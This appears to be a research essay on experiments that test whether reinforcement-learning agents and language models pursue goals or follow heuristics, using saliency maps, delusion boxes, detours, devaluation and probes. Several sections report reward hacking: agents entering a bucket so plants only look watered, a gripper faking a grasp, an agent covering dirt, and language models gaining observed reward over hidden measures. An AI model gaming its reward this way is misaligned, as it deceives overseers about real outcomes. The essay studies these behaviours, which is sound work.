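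Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, which lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps can highlight this tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If it is, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when someone moves it. The highlighting became weaker when they shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball, paddle and bricks to the left together, but this didn't preserve the highlighting pattern either.

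The result shows that the original map was poor evidence of aiming, because the highlighting depends on where the tunnel is on the screen. Atrey and colleagues also conclude that agents don't aim at every possible tunnel, but their measurements don't establish this, because they recorded how strongly the tunnel was highlighted, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at tunnels everywhere and still produce uneven maps. A more direct test would be to count how often the ball enters a moved tunnel and compare that with how often it does so under a policy that only keeps the ball in play.

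Their experiment on Amidar did measure behaviour. In this game, similar to Pac-Man, the player travels along passages while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or, because the game is deterministic, it might be using the score to look up its next move. They manipulated the score in four ways:

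- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The experiment used 50 samples and followed each game for 1,000 steps. All four manipulations changed how much reward the agent accumulated, typically because it died early. The score display therefore helps control the agent's behaviour, although the displayed number has no bearing on where the enemies are. Yet the score stayed about as salient as before, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

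The early deaths fit the lookup explanation better than a goal of raising the score. An agent with that goal would still need to stay alive, whereas one that uses the score to track its position in the game would make moves suited to a different point in the game. But the deaths could also be a capability failure, since the agent may never have seen a falling score or one near 3,000. Because the manipulations changed the displayed score regardless of what the agent did, we would have to let it choose between an action that raises only the display and one that earns real points to test whether it pursues a high displayed score.

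Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with memory. Such an agent may carry traces of earlier interventions into later steps, so it may have different information to act on even when the current image is the same.

### Keys on a display

Keys and Chests accidentally tests whether the agent responds to what it sees or to what is true. The agent had learned to collect keys, even ones it could not use. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues saw the agent occasionally spend the rest of the episode trying to collect these displayed keys, although it still had chests to open.

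The display may trigger a heuristic of moving towards anything that looks like a key. Alternatively, the agent may have a proxy goal of collecting keys and be wrong about which ones are available. Keys were scarce in training, so the display probably rarely showed several at once, and the agent had little chance to learn that it can't pick up the displayed keys.

The agent's persistence would follow from a goal combined with a false belief, as well as from a heuristic. We would usually expect an agent with a goal to give up at some point, so persistence would seem to favour the heuristic. But this agent has no memory, so, like a mouse stuck in a dead end of Maze I, it can't tell that it has already failed many times.

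The behaviour counts against one version of the goal, wanting to *have* keys, because an agent that wanted this and could read the display would have no reason to chase keys it already had.

One way to separate the two readings is to move the displayed keys to a part of the screen that the agent can approach only through a corridor that first leads away from them. An agent that takes them for real keys and can plan a route should follow the corridor, while one drawn only to their shape should push against the nearest wall. The level also needs a real key in a similar position, to check that the agent can find such a route. Blanking the display wouldn't separate the two readings, since both predict that the chase would stop.

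### Choosing between the object and its image

The screening-off argument compares one agent in two worlds that look the same. We can avoid the problem by giving the agent a choice and comparing what two hypotheses about its goal predict from the same observations. Suppose the agent can press one of two switches. The first locks a real coin in place but hides it from the screen, and the second destroys the coin but leaves its image on the screen. If the agent knows what the switches do, it should press the first if it pursues the coin and the second if it pursues the image.

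*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the general form of this choice. Its *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. The box transforms each observation from the world using a program the agent has chosen, then passes the result to the agent. At first, the box leaves everything unchanged.

Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with the box. All four are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and that no real computer could run. The reinforcement-learning agent would program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. They argue that it would do so once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. The threshold is 67% for r̄ = 0.5 and 91% for r̄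 = 0.9. The goal-seeking agent would show itself observations that satisfy its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly, because the box hides the part of the world it could still learn about.

These are arguments rather than experiments, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that they are not complete proofs. The result for the goal-seeking agent also depends on Ring and Orseau defining its goal as a condition on its observations alone, which makes seeing the goal achieved the same as achieving it. An agent that valued its best estimate of the state would have less reason to use the box, because it could predict that the box would change only what it saw.

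Nobody writes down what a trained network values, so testing it with an actual delusion box could help us find out. For the test to work, the agent must have some way of knowing what the box does. Training must also not have rewarded it for using the box, because then we would only be observing a behaviour that training had reinforced.

The best-known working example fails the second requirement. In Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering environment, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the plants that *look* watered. If the agent steps into a bucket, every plant looks watered, but their actual state doesn't change. A hidden performance measure counts the plants that are actually watered.

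Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on each environment in their collection. They report that both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden measures wherever these differed from the reward. We would expect this when training rewards the appearance. An agent could end up in the bucket because its goal is to make the plants look watered, or because it follows the rule "go to the bucket and stay there". Leike and colleagues also ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants. If a sprinkler produced the same observations as the bucket, no policy could treat the two differently.

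*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a tile that lets the agent replace every reward reading with a number around 10¹⁶. The tile illustrates *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Similar behaviour can appear without such a tile. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) mentions a robotic gripper that learned to position itself between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

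Measuring only an agent's training reward can completely hide the difference. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent could cover dirt instead of removing it. Its final policy covered dirt twice, delivered none, and scored 23 on the proxy reward but 0 on the true reward. A second agent, trained with an added constraint, also scored 23 on the proxy reward, but it never covered dirt and scored 2 out of a possible 4 on the true reward.

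In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the tomato environment. The models had not been trained on the task, so their behaviour can't be a habit reinforced by the bucket's reward. Over 100 episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden measure. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking also scored higher on the observed reward than on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, which suggests that it didn't use the bucket.

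Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, their prompts didn't state the objective and gave the models only the grid, their identity and the available actions. A model could enter the bucket just to find out what it does. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was only about a quarter of the estimated maximum of 55, so it was far from making full use of the bucket.

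They tested whether stating the objective helps, but in a different environment, where the agent should complete laps of a track. Stating it raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the objective. They conclude that unclear prompts are not the main cause of the failures, but the agent cannot alter its observations in the lap task. A better test for the tomatoes would be to explain to the model what the bucket does, then ask it in some runs to keep the plants watered and in others to make them look watered. If it used the bucket equally often in both, its choice would not depend on which outcome it was asked for.

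A good score can be misleading too. In an environment that tests whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao found that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked into the tile and, when it was shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

Agents can also fail at a task when a delusion box is present, even if they don't prefer the box. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward for finishing and also for relieving three artificial needs (to explore, to grasp and to open). Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero without changing anything in the maze. With this action, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded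 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

This looks like a strong preference for feeling satisfied over finishing the task, but Metoyer shows that the reward doesn't favour giving up. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each step pays the drop in D, so the payments over an episode add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

All three needs start at 0.5, so D₀ is 0.75, and an agent that never finishes the task can't earn more than that. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 sampled layouts for each task and found that resetting the needs once or twice and also finishing the task earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

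The agents that failed still chose their actions almost at random, so the result is a failure of learning and not evidence of a goal. Metoyer labels an agent a "tamper-looper" if it uses the reset more than five times per episode. An agent that picks among the seven actions at random would use it about 91 times in a full 640-step episode. A random agent would therefore be a useful matched control in any experiment that counts how often agents alter their own inputs.

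Metoyer also found that a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of the first task, while a penalty of 0.01 left it at 3 of 20. A modest penalty can therefore prevent the learning failure. This result doesn't measure how much a trained agent values its needs, because the penalty applied during training and produced different agents. To measure that, we would have to introduce the penalty after training and make it visible to the agent.

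### Paying to check

An agent that cares about a fact should sometimes be willing to give something up to find out whether it is true. Suppose a level contains two identical-looking coins, a real one worth 10 and a fake one worth nothing, and the agent can touch only one. The coin on the right is real 70% of the time. The agent can switch on a lamp that lights up the real coin, but doing so takes 1 off the agent's score.

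Without the lamp, an agent that wants the real coin should go right, for an expected value of 7. If it pays 1 for the lamp, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it should pay, as it should at any price below 3. An agent that only wants to touch something that looks like a coin can do so with or without the lamp, so it has no reason to pay.

We should vary the odds and the price, because an agent that buys the light once may only be following the rule "switch on the lamp, then go to the lit coin". If the right-hand coin is real 95% of the time, checking is worth only 0.5, so an agent that pursues the real coin should stop paying 1 for it, while one that follows the rule would keep paying. The agent must be able to see the odds and the price, or it can't adjust to them. We should also include levels in which both coins are real and the agent can see that they are. If it still pays for the lamp there, it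 may be curious or attracted to the light.

An agent that is willing to check a coin may still just be seeking another appearance, such as a coin lit by a lamp. Using several kinds of check makes this explanation less likely, especially if the agent has never used some of them to find coins. For instance, it might have learned during training that a scale shows whether an object is solid, but only in levels without coins. If it then gives something up to weigh a coin, a rule about lamps can't be the reason.

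### Training on cases where appearance and fact come apart

Training can also give an agent a reason to distinguish an object from its appearance. Varied training removed one misleading cue, the floor, for Déletang and colleagues' agent B, but B still found the pill by sight. To learn whether B distinguishes pills from things that look like pills, we would have to include fake pills and give B a way to tell them apart, either through an observable difference or through some way of checking.

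If real and fake pills give the agent exactly the same observations until it has to choose, it can't learn to pick the real one, however long it trains. The reward depends on which pill is real, but the policy doesn't receive that information. Leike and colleagues describe a remedy in which agents also learn about the reward of states other than the one they are in, for example from human preferences or stories. An agent with several sources of information can notice that one of them is wrong. In the tomato environment, a report from someone outside the bucket could serve this purpose.

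Training of this kind can also teach the agent new heuristics. If every fake coin in training has a faint grey edge, the agent can learn to avoid grey edges without caring whether a coin is real. The test should therefore use fakes without that edge, and let the agent detect them by a method it has already used for another purpose. An agent that avoids only the familiar fakes has probably learned a cue. If it goes out of its way to check the coins and then avoids the new fakes, it is much more likely that its goal depends on whether a coin is real.

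## Putting new obstacles in the way

An agent that pays to check a coin has found a new way to get what it is after. Psychologists have long treated such flexibility as the mark of a goal. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both take the straight path if nothing is in the way. When a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and never go round it, but when a wall separates the lovers, Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path, climbing the wall or finding a way round.

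Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, built a theory of purposive behaviour on a similar idea. In 1930, he and C. H. Honzik gave rats a short, a middle and a long route to food. The short and middle routes shared their last stretch. The rats learned to prefer the short route, and to take the middle one if the short one was blocked near its start. Tolman and Honzik then blocked the shared stretch. A rat that works through its habits in order should back out and try the middle route, which leads to the same block. Most of the rats took the long route instead. The most informative obstacle is therefore one that also blocks the agent's second choice.

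### Blocking the familiar route

In the strip with a high wall ahead and a tunnel entrance behind, an agent that takes the tunnel has passed James's test once. But if training included any tunnels, the agent may just have learned the rule "if there is a wall ahead, go into the tunnel". A few related levels can expose such a rule, as in this hand-worked illustration:

| Level | Pursues the right-hand end | Presses right, jumps at obstacles | Enters a tunnel when a wall is ahead |
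|---|---|---|---|
| No wall, tunnel present | Runs along the track | Runs along the track | Runs along the track |
| Wall, tunnel leads past it | Takes the tunnel | Stays at the wall | Takes the tunnel |
| Wall, tunnel visibly leads back to the start, ladder leads over | Takes the ladder | Stays at the wall | Takes the tunnel |
| Wall, no tunnel, ladder further back | Takes the ladder | Stays at the wall | Stays at the wall |

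Someone could extend the last rule to cover ladders, and the experimenter could then add a lift or a movable crate. Route-finding in Maze I was only a mild version of this test, because the new mazes were of a familiar kind.

The agent must also be able to see the obstacle until it reaches the way round. Many game screens scroll with the player, so the wall may leave the screen as the agent walks back towards the tunnel. An agent without memory will then see an ordinary stretch of track and turn round, and it would pace back and forth whatever its goal was. The level should therefore keep the wall and the tunnel entrance on screen together.

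Trained agents usually act with some randomness, so a rule-follower will occasionally reach the tunnel by chance. The experimenter can estimate how often by running the "press right" program with the same amount of randomness. Recording the whole path also helps, because an agent that turns round at once and one that reaches the tunnel after two hundred collisions with the wall both count as successes, though only the first looks like it is pursuing a goal.

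### Raising the price

We can also vary the length of a detour to measure how far an agent will go for its supposed goal. Suppose an agent seems to pursue keys. We place a key behind a wall and move the gap in the wall further away from level to level, so that fetching the key takes 3 steps, then 9, 15 and 21. A short time limit lets the agent collect either the key or a coin, but not both. We then plot how often the agent chooses the key at each detour length.

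A falling curve alone proves little, because a distant key may also be a weaker cue. The useful comparison is between walking distance and distance on the screen, which a wall can separate. We can fit

P(key) = σ(a − b × steps to the key − c × straight-line distance)

where σ is the same S-shaped function that Brown and Young used for choices between objects. If b is large and c is near zero, the agent's choice depends on what the key costs. If c is large and b is near zero, it depends on how close the key looks. Straight-line distance had its own influence on the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied.

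A flat curve is hard to interpret too. With the discount factor of 0.999 common in these games, a detour has to be nearly 700 steps long to halve the value of an outcome, so an agent that had learned to pursue keys would accept almost any detour the level has room for. The time limit solves this problem by forcing the agent to give up something else if it takes the detour.

Psychologists use a related method, the progress ratio task, in which a person must do more work for each successive reward of the same size. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested the persistence of language models in two ways. In one test, the model has to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapses partway through, and the model can either rebuild it or give up. In the other, the model estimates the height of a block from noisy measurements.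 It can take any number of measurements, but each one improves the estimate less than the last.

They point out that a high count of measurements can reflect habit instead of effort, because language models sometimes get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output. The filings pressed against the card are persistent too. A test that raises the effort required is therefore most informative when the agent changes its choice as that effort increases, rather than carrying on as before.

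### When failure means inability

An agent that takes an unfamiliar detour is probably pursuing something at the other end. Failure to take the detour is weaker evidence that the agent has no such goal, because it may have the goal but be unable to find the way.

Suppose an agent that follows a rule would complete the detour by chance 5% of the time, and that we start out thinking the agent is equally likely to have a goal or follow a rule. If an agent with the goal would complete the detour 95% of the time, success raises the probability of a goal to 95% and failure lowers it to 5%. If the detour is so hard that an agent with the goal would complete it only 30% of the time, success still raises the probability to 86%, but failure lowers it only to 42%, so failure is very little evidence against a goal.

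*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* was originally going to include grids in which fog hides the squares that the model hasn't yet come near. On these grids, the main model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and revisited dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or weren't pursuing the goal, so they used only grids without fog.

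### A control trained on the supposed goal

One remedy is to train a second agent, as a control, directly on the goal that the first agent is supposed to have, and give both the same test. If the control takes the tunnel and the original agent doesn't, that kind of network is capable of taking the detour. If both fail, the original agent's failure isn't evidence that it lacks the goal.

The control is hard to build. In the strip, rewarding the right-hand end instead of the coin would produce the same agent, because it reaches both at the same moment on every training level. We could instead reward the control for reaching the end on levels with walls and tunnels, but then it would have practised the skill we are testing. A better plan is to give both agents practice with tunnels on levels where the target is something unrelated, such as a flag, and to train only the control to reach the end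 by varied routes. Both would then know how tunnels work, though the control would still have had more practice at choosing between routes.

The nearest published example comes from Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can read. One part of the agent lists the objects on the screen, another calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree then chooses the action. In Pong, the tree depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle, and made little use of information about the ball.

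This works because the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%, and the ball flickers on the screen while the paddle doesn't. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, their readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the ordinary networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

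Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the readable agent again. The new agent could play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. The ball and the agent's own paddle therefore provide enough information to play, so the test the original agent failed was not impossible. This is a good control for the original readable agent, which received the same kind of object list, but a weaker one for the ordinary networks, which have to find a flickering ball in the raw picture.

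The experiment shows more clearly which feature controls the agent than whether the agent is pursuing a goal or following a heuristic. An agent following the rule "stay level with the other paddle" would fail when that paddle disappeared. So would an agent with the goal of returning the ball that had only learned to locate it by watching the opponent. The retrained agent shows that there is another way to return the ball, but not that the original agent had the skill to use it.

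Some evidence suggests that ordinary Pong agents do carry information about the ball. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict where the ball would arrive on the agent's side from the activity in the last layer of its network. For an agent trained against the built-in opponent, a linear prediction accounted for 41% of the variation, compared with 55% and 57% for agents trained against earlier versions of themselves. But the position of the opponent's paddle also indicates where the ball is, so some of that 41% might come from the network tracking the paddle instead of the ball. Repeating the measurement with the opponent hidden would show how much of the 41% remains without that cue.

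He and colleagues also noticed that the ordinary agent perfected a shot to the top or bottom of the court that the built-in opponent can't return. Changing the opponent can therefore take away a winning shot as well as a cue, and we can't tell from a low score alone which loss caused it.

### Comparing performance with ability

Where researchers can't train a control, they can measure the abilities a task requires and calculate how well the agent would do if it used them fully. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as

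GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow, so an agent with poor abilities can still score 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what the agent can do.

In their simplest task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The relevant ability is estimating heights, so the researchers also gave each model a separate task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors from the separate task to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

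Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. A tower of two random blocks is 16 centimetres high on average, and the tallest possible is 18. Suppose also that the model's measured errors imply it should find the best pair 80% of the time and the next best otherwise. If it used its full ability, its towers would average 17.6 centimetres. If they average only 17, its score is (17 − 16) / (17.6 − 16), or about 0.63.

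In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers while random events and irrelevant text interfered, and do all of this without being told the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

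Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its measured ability.

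These models are now old, so the method is of more interest than their scores. It assumes that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. Otherwise, a planning problem would look like a lack of effort. It also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model were equally careless on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score.

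Everitt and colleagues measured pursuit of a goal stated in the prompt. To study a proxy goal, we would have to replace the return on the stated goal with the return on the proxy. Suppose that, in levels with a flag as the target, an agent finds the tunnel entrance 95% of the time and gets through the tunnel 90% of the times it enters. If it uses these abilities to reach the right-hand end, it should get past the wall in about 86% of runs. If it gets past in only 10%, and a random agent does so in 2%, its score is about 0.1, and we could no longer attribute the failure to a lack of skill with tunnels.

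However, a score near 1 would not be enough to identify a goal, because a lookup table that gave equally good moves in the separate tasks and the combined one would also score 1. The method makes failure more informative, but how to interpret success still depends on whether the obstacle was new.

### Making the test easier

The third remedy is to make the task easier. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation when an agent fails an easier test than when it fails a harder one.

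Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this on a large scale with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In the Pong variation, the program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, so the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back.

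With this change, the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is. The game should otherwise be easier for the agent, because the opponent starts late for the next ball. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. An agent trained with DQN, the method that first made deep networks successful at Atari games, fell from 19 to −15, and one trained with PPO, another standard method, fell from 18 to −15. An agent trained with IMPALA, which used a more complex network than most of the others, fell only from 9 to 6. The shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle is therefore common among Pong agents, but training doesn't always produce it.

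Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with one to four variations each, without further training. Every type of agent did worse overall on the variations. To check that the variations simplified the games, they also tested people on 15 of the games and one variation of each. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. People did much better on the variation in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

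IMPALA's score, measured above that of an agent moving at random, fell by more than half on 10 of the same 15 games. The other standard deep agents lost even more. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons.

The comparison with people is uneven because the agents were frozen, whereas people had 15 minutes to learn the variation. Everyone also played the variation last, after practising the original for up to half an hour. The analysis dropped the best and worst quarters of each person's games in each condition, so it may have excluded the first confused attempts at the variation. The results show that people can quickly do well on these variations, but not that they do so from the first game. In two of the ten games in which IMPALA lost most of its score, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, people didn't find the variation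 easier than the original either.

### Easier but unfamiliar

A change can make a game easier for anyone who understands it and still produce images unfamiliar to the network. One variation of Boxing changes only the colour of the player's own figure, to red. The PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 and IMPALA's from 94 to −3. Even an agent with a firm goal of landing punches would fail if it could no longer find itself on the screen. Blüml and colleagues have good evidence that vision was the problem. They trained another agent with the same method but gave it simple masks marking the objects instead of the raw picture, and it scored 96 in both versions.

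In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points. The HackAtari variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so the way to the joey is safe. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. This is strong evidence that the agent wasn't trying to reach the joey, but it doesn't separate a goal of punching monkeys from a habit of punching them, because either would lead to a score of 0 when there are no monkeys.

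In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. The PPO agent averaged 31 crossings in the original game, about 8 when all the cars stood still, and 39 in a variation that stops the cars at the edge. The agent can therefore benefit from an easier game, and its failure has something to do with stationary cars in unfamiliar places. It may have learned to wait until a car has passed, which never happens if the car isn't moving. IMPALA managed 35 crossings with the cars standing still, compared with 33 in the original game, so a trained network can solve the level.

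A fall in score on an easier level therefore shows that the agent depended on something the edit changed. It does not show whether that was a rule of action, a goal the edit put out of reach, or the ability to recognise objects. Blüml and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret.

Recording what the agent does would help more than collecting more scores. In Pong, we could compare the position of the agent's paddle with that of the motionless opponent. If the agent lines up with the opponent and stays there while the ball goes past, it is using the shortcut. If it wanders or jitters, the unfamiliar picture may just have disrupted it. In a second variation, the opponent could move at random while the ball flies towards it but still return the ball. This would look at least as unfamiliar, but the opponent's paddle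 would still be informative when the agent needs it. If the agent coped with this variation but not with the motionless opponent, unfamiliarity alone would be a poor explanation for the failure.

### A language model in a grid world

The GPT-OSS-20B study combines several of these ideas. The model saw a text version of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with a single route between any two squares. The researchers compared each move with those an optimal route-finder would make. Accuracy fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. In one set of tests, it dropped from 100% in open grids to 67% in full mazes.

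They then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90°, transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids for each change, no measure of performance differed significantly. This counts against crude habits such as preferring to go right.

Testing on reflected or rotated grids doesn't count against the rule "take any free step that brings you closer to the goal square", because the rule's steps are reflected or rotated too. Under this rule, every step in an open grid is optimal, and performance gets worse as walls force longer detours. The model shows broadly the same pattern. A short program that follows the rule would be a simple matched control, and its accuracy in full mazes would show how much of the model's 67% requires more than the rule.

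A model following that rule would find the tests with keys harder to pass. The model always solved the grids with a locked door and a key, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. But it might just have followed the routine "get the key, open the door, go to the goal", since the prompt explains what keys and doors do, and both are common in stories and games. The researchers therefore removed the door and left the key. The model picked up the key in only 17% of runs and reached the goal in 98.9%. It mostly fetched the key only when it needed it, as an agent pursuing the goal square would.

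The useless key still attracted the agent somewhat. Of the moves that weren't optimal, 75% went towards it. Each step on a grid takes the agent either nearer to a given square or further away, so we might expect around half by chance. However, 97.2% of moves in these runs were optimal, so the 75% is based on a small number of moves.

In a further test, the grid has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which is more than three standard errors above 50%. The fairest baseline is how often the model takes the same path when the key is absent, since it might prefer that path anyway. The researchers built a matched control grid without the key, but they used it mainly to compare success and overall behaviour.

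They report that the key slightly lowered the model's success, from 75.5% to 71.4%, and that the squares visited in runs with and without the key overlapped by only 66% on average. Neither figure shows much. With about 100 runs in each condition, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. A model that chose at random between two equal paths would take different ones in half of all pairs of runs, even on identical grids.

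The two tests also give a rough idea of how far the model will go out of its way for the key. It usually picked up the key when one of the shortest paths passed through it, but not when fetching it generally meant extra steps. This is consistent with a weak attraction that the stated goal outweighs, although the grids also differed in other ways. A better test would move the key away from the path one step at a time and record how often the model still picks it up. The results could show whether the attraction depends on the number of steps or on how near the key appears in the text.

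The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. This is relevant to the problem of inability, because a move that is bad in the real grid might be good in the grid as the model represents it. The better kind of probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but it was poor at finding walls. Reconstruction accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move.

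On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right in the reconstructed one. The researchers take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal pursuit. They may be right, but some wrong moves will be right by chance in any slightly different grid. In a fairly open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, while in a maze usually only one is. The share of wrong moves that were right in the reconstruction was 88% in the most open grids that had any wrong moves and 37% in full mazes, as we would expect if chance played a large part. Testing the same moves against reconstructions from other runs would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

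The moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The match with the reconstructed grid improved when the researchers accepted any of the probe's 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the model and the goal. But a looser standard makes more moves count as correct, whatever the model represents.

Another set of probes tried to predict the model's next moves. The best of them predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards. For sequences of five moves, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, but the probes got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guesses, but repeating one direction would also beat 0.1%, because routes often continue in a straight line.

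The researchers altered the model's activity using activity from grids in which the model or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's move only when they did it in all layers at once and at particular places in the text. The reconstructed maps therefore correlate with the model's choices, but the experiments haven't shown that the model uses them to choose its route.

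## Changing what the outcome is worth

A detour test blocks the usual route to an outcome. Another test leaves the route open but makes the outcome no longer worth having. An agent that acts to get the outcome should then stop, whereas one that follows a heuristic should carry on. Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation* and have used it for over forty years to separate goal-directed action from habit in animals.

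### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever again without giving them any food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

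The control group was needed because the procedure itself might make a rat press less, by upsetting it or putting it off food in general. Both groups acquired an aversion, but only one group's aversion was to the food the lever produced. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The test must take place without food because even a habit will weaken if it keeps producing something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, some rats learned to avoid sucrose pellets after injections of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, while others had harmless salt injections. Without pellets, both groups pressed the levers about equally often. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. The rewarded test alone would have made their behaviour look goal-directed.

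In a common version, two levers produce different foods, and the experimenters devalue one food. An ill or sluggish rat will press both levers less, so the difference between the levers is a cleaner measure than presses on a single lever. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the experimenters devalued one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. During a five-minute test without food, all three groups of rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever.

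According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats usually stop pressing a lever after its outcome is devalued if they have had moderate training, but keep pressing if they have had extensive training. This finding is about how control shifts in an animal's brain. It gives us little reason to expect that a network trained by a different process will also shift to habit, even after 200 million steps.

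### Breaking the link

The second criterion is whether the animal stops when its action no longer makes a difference. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, lists manipulations of this kind alongside devaluation. In *contingency degradation*, the food stays as attractive as before, but the experimenter also provides it when the animal does nothing. A simple measure of the link is

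ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

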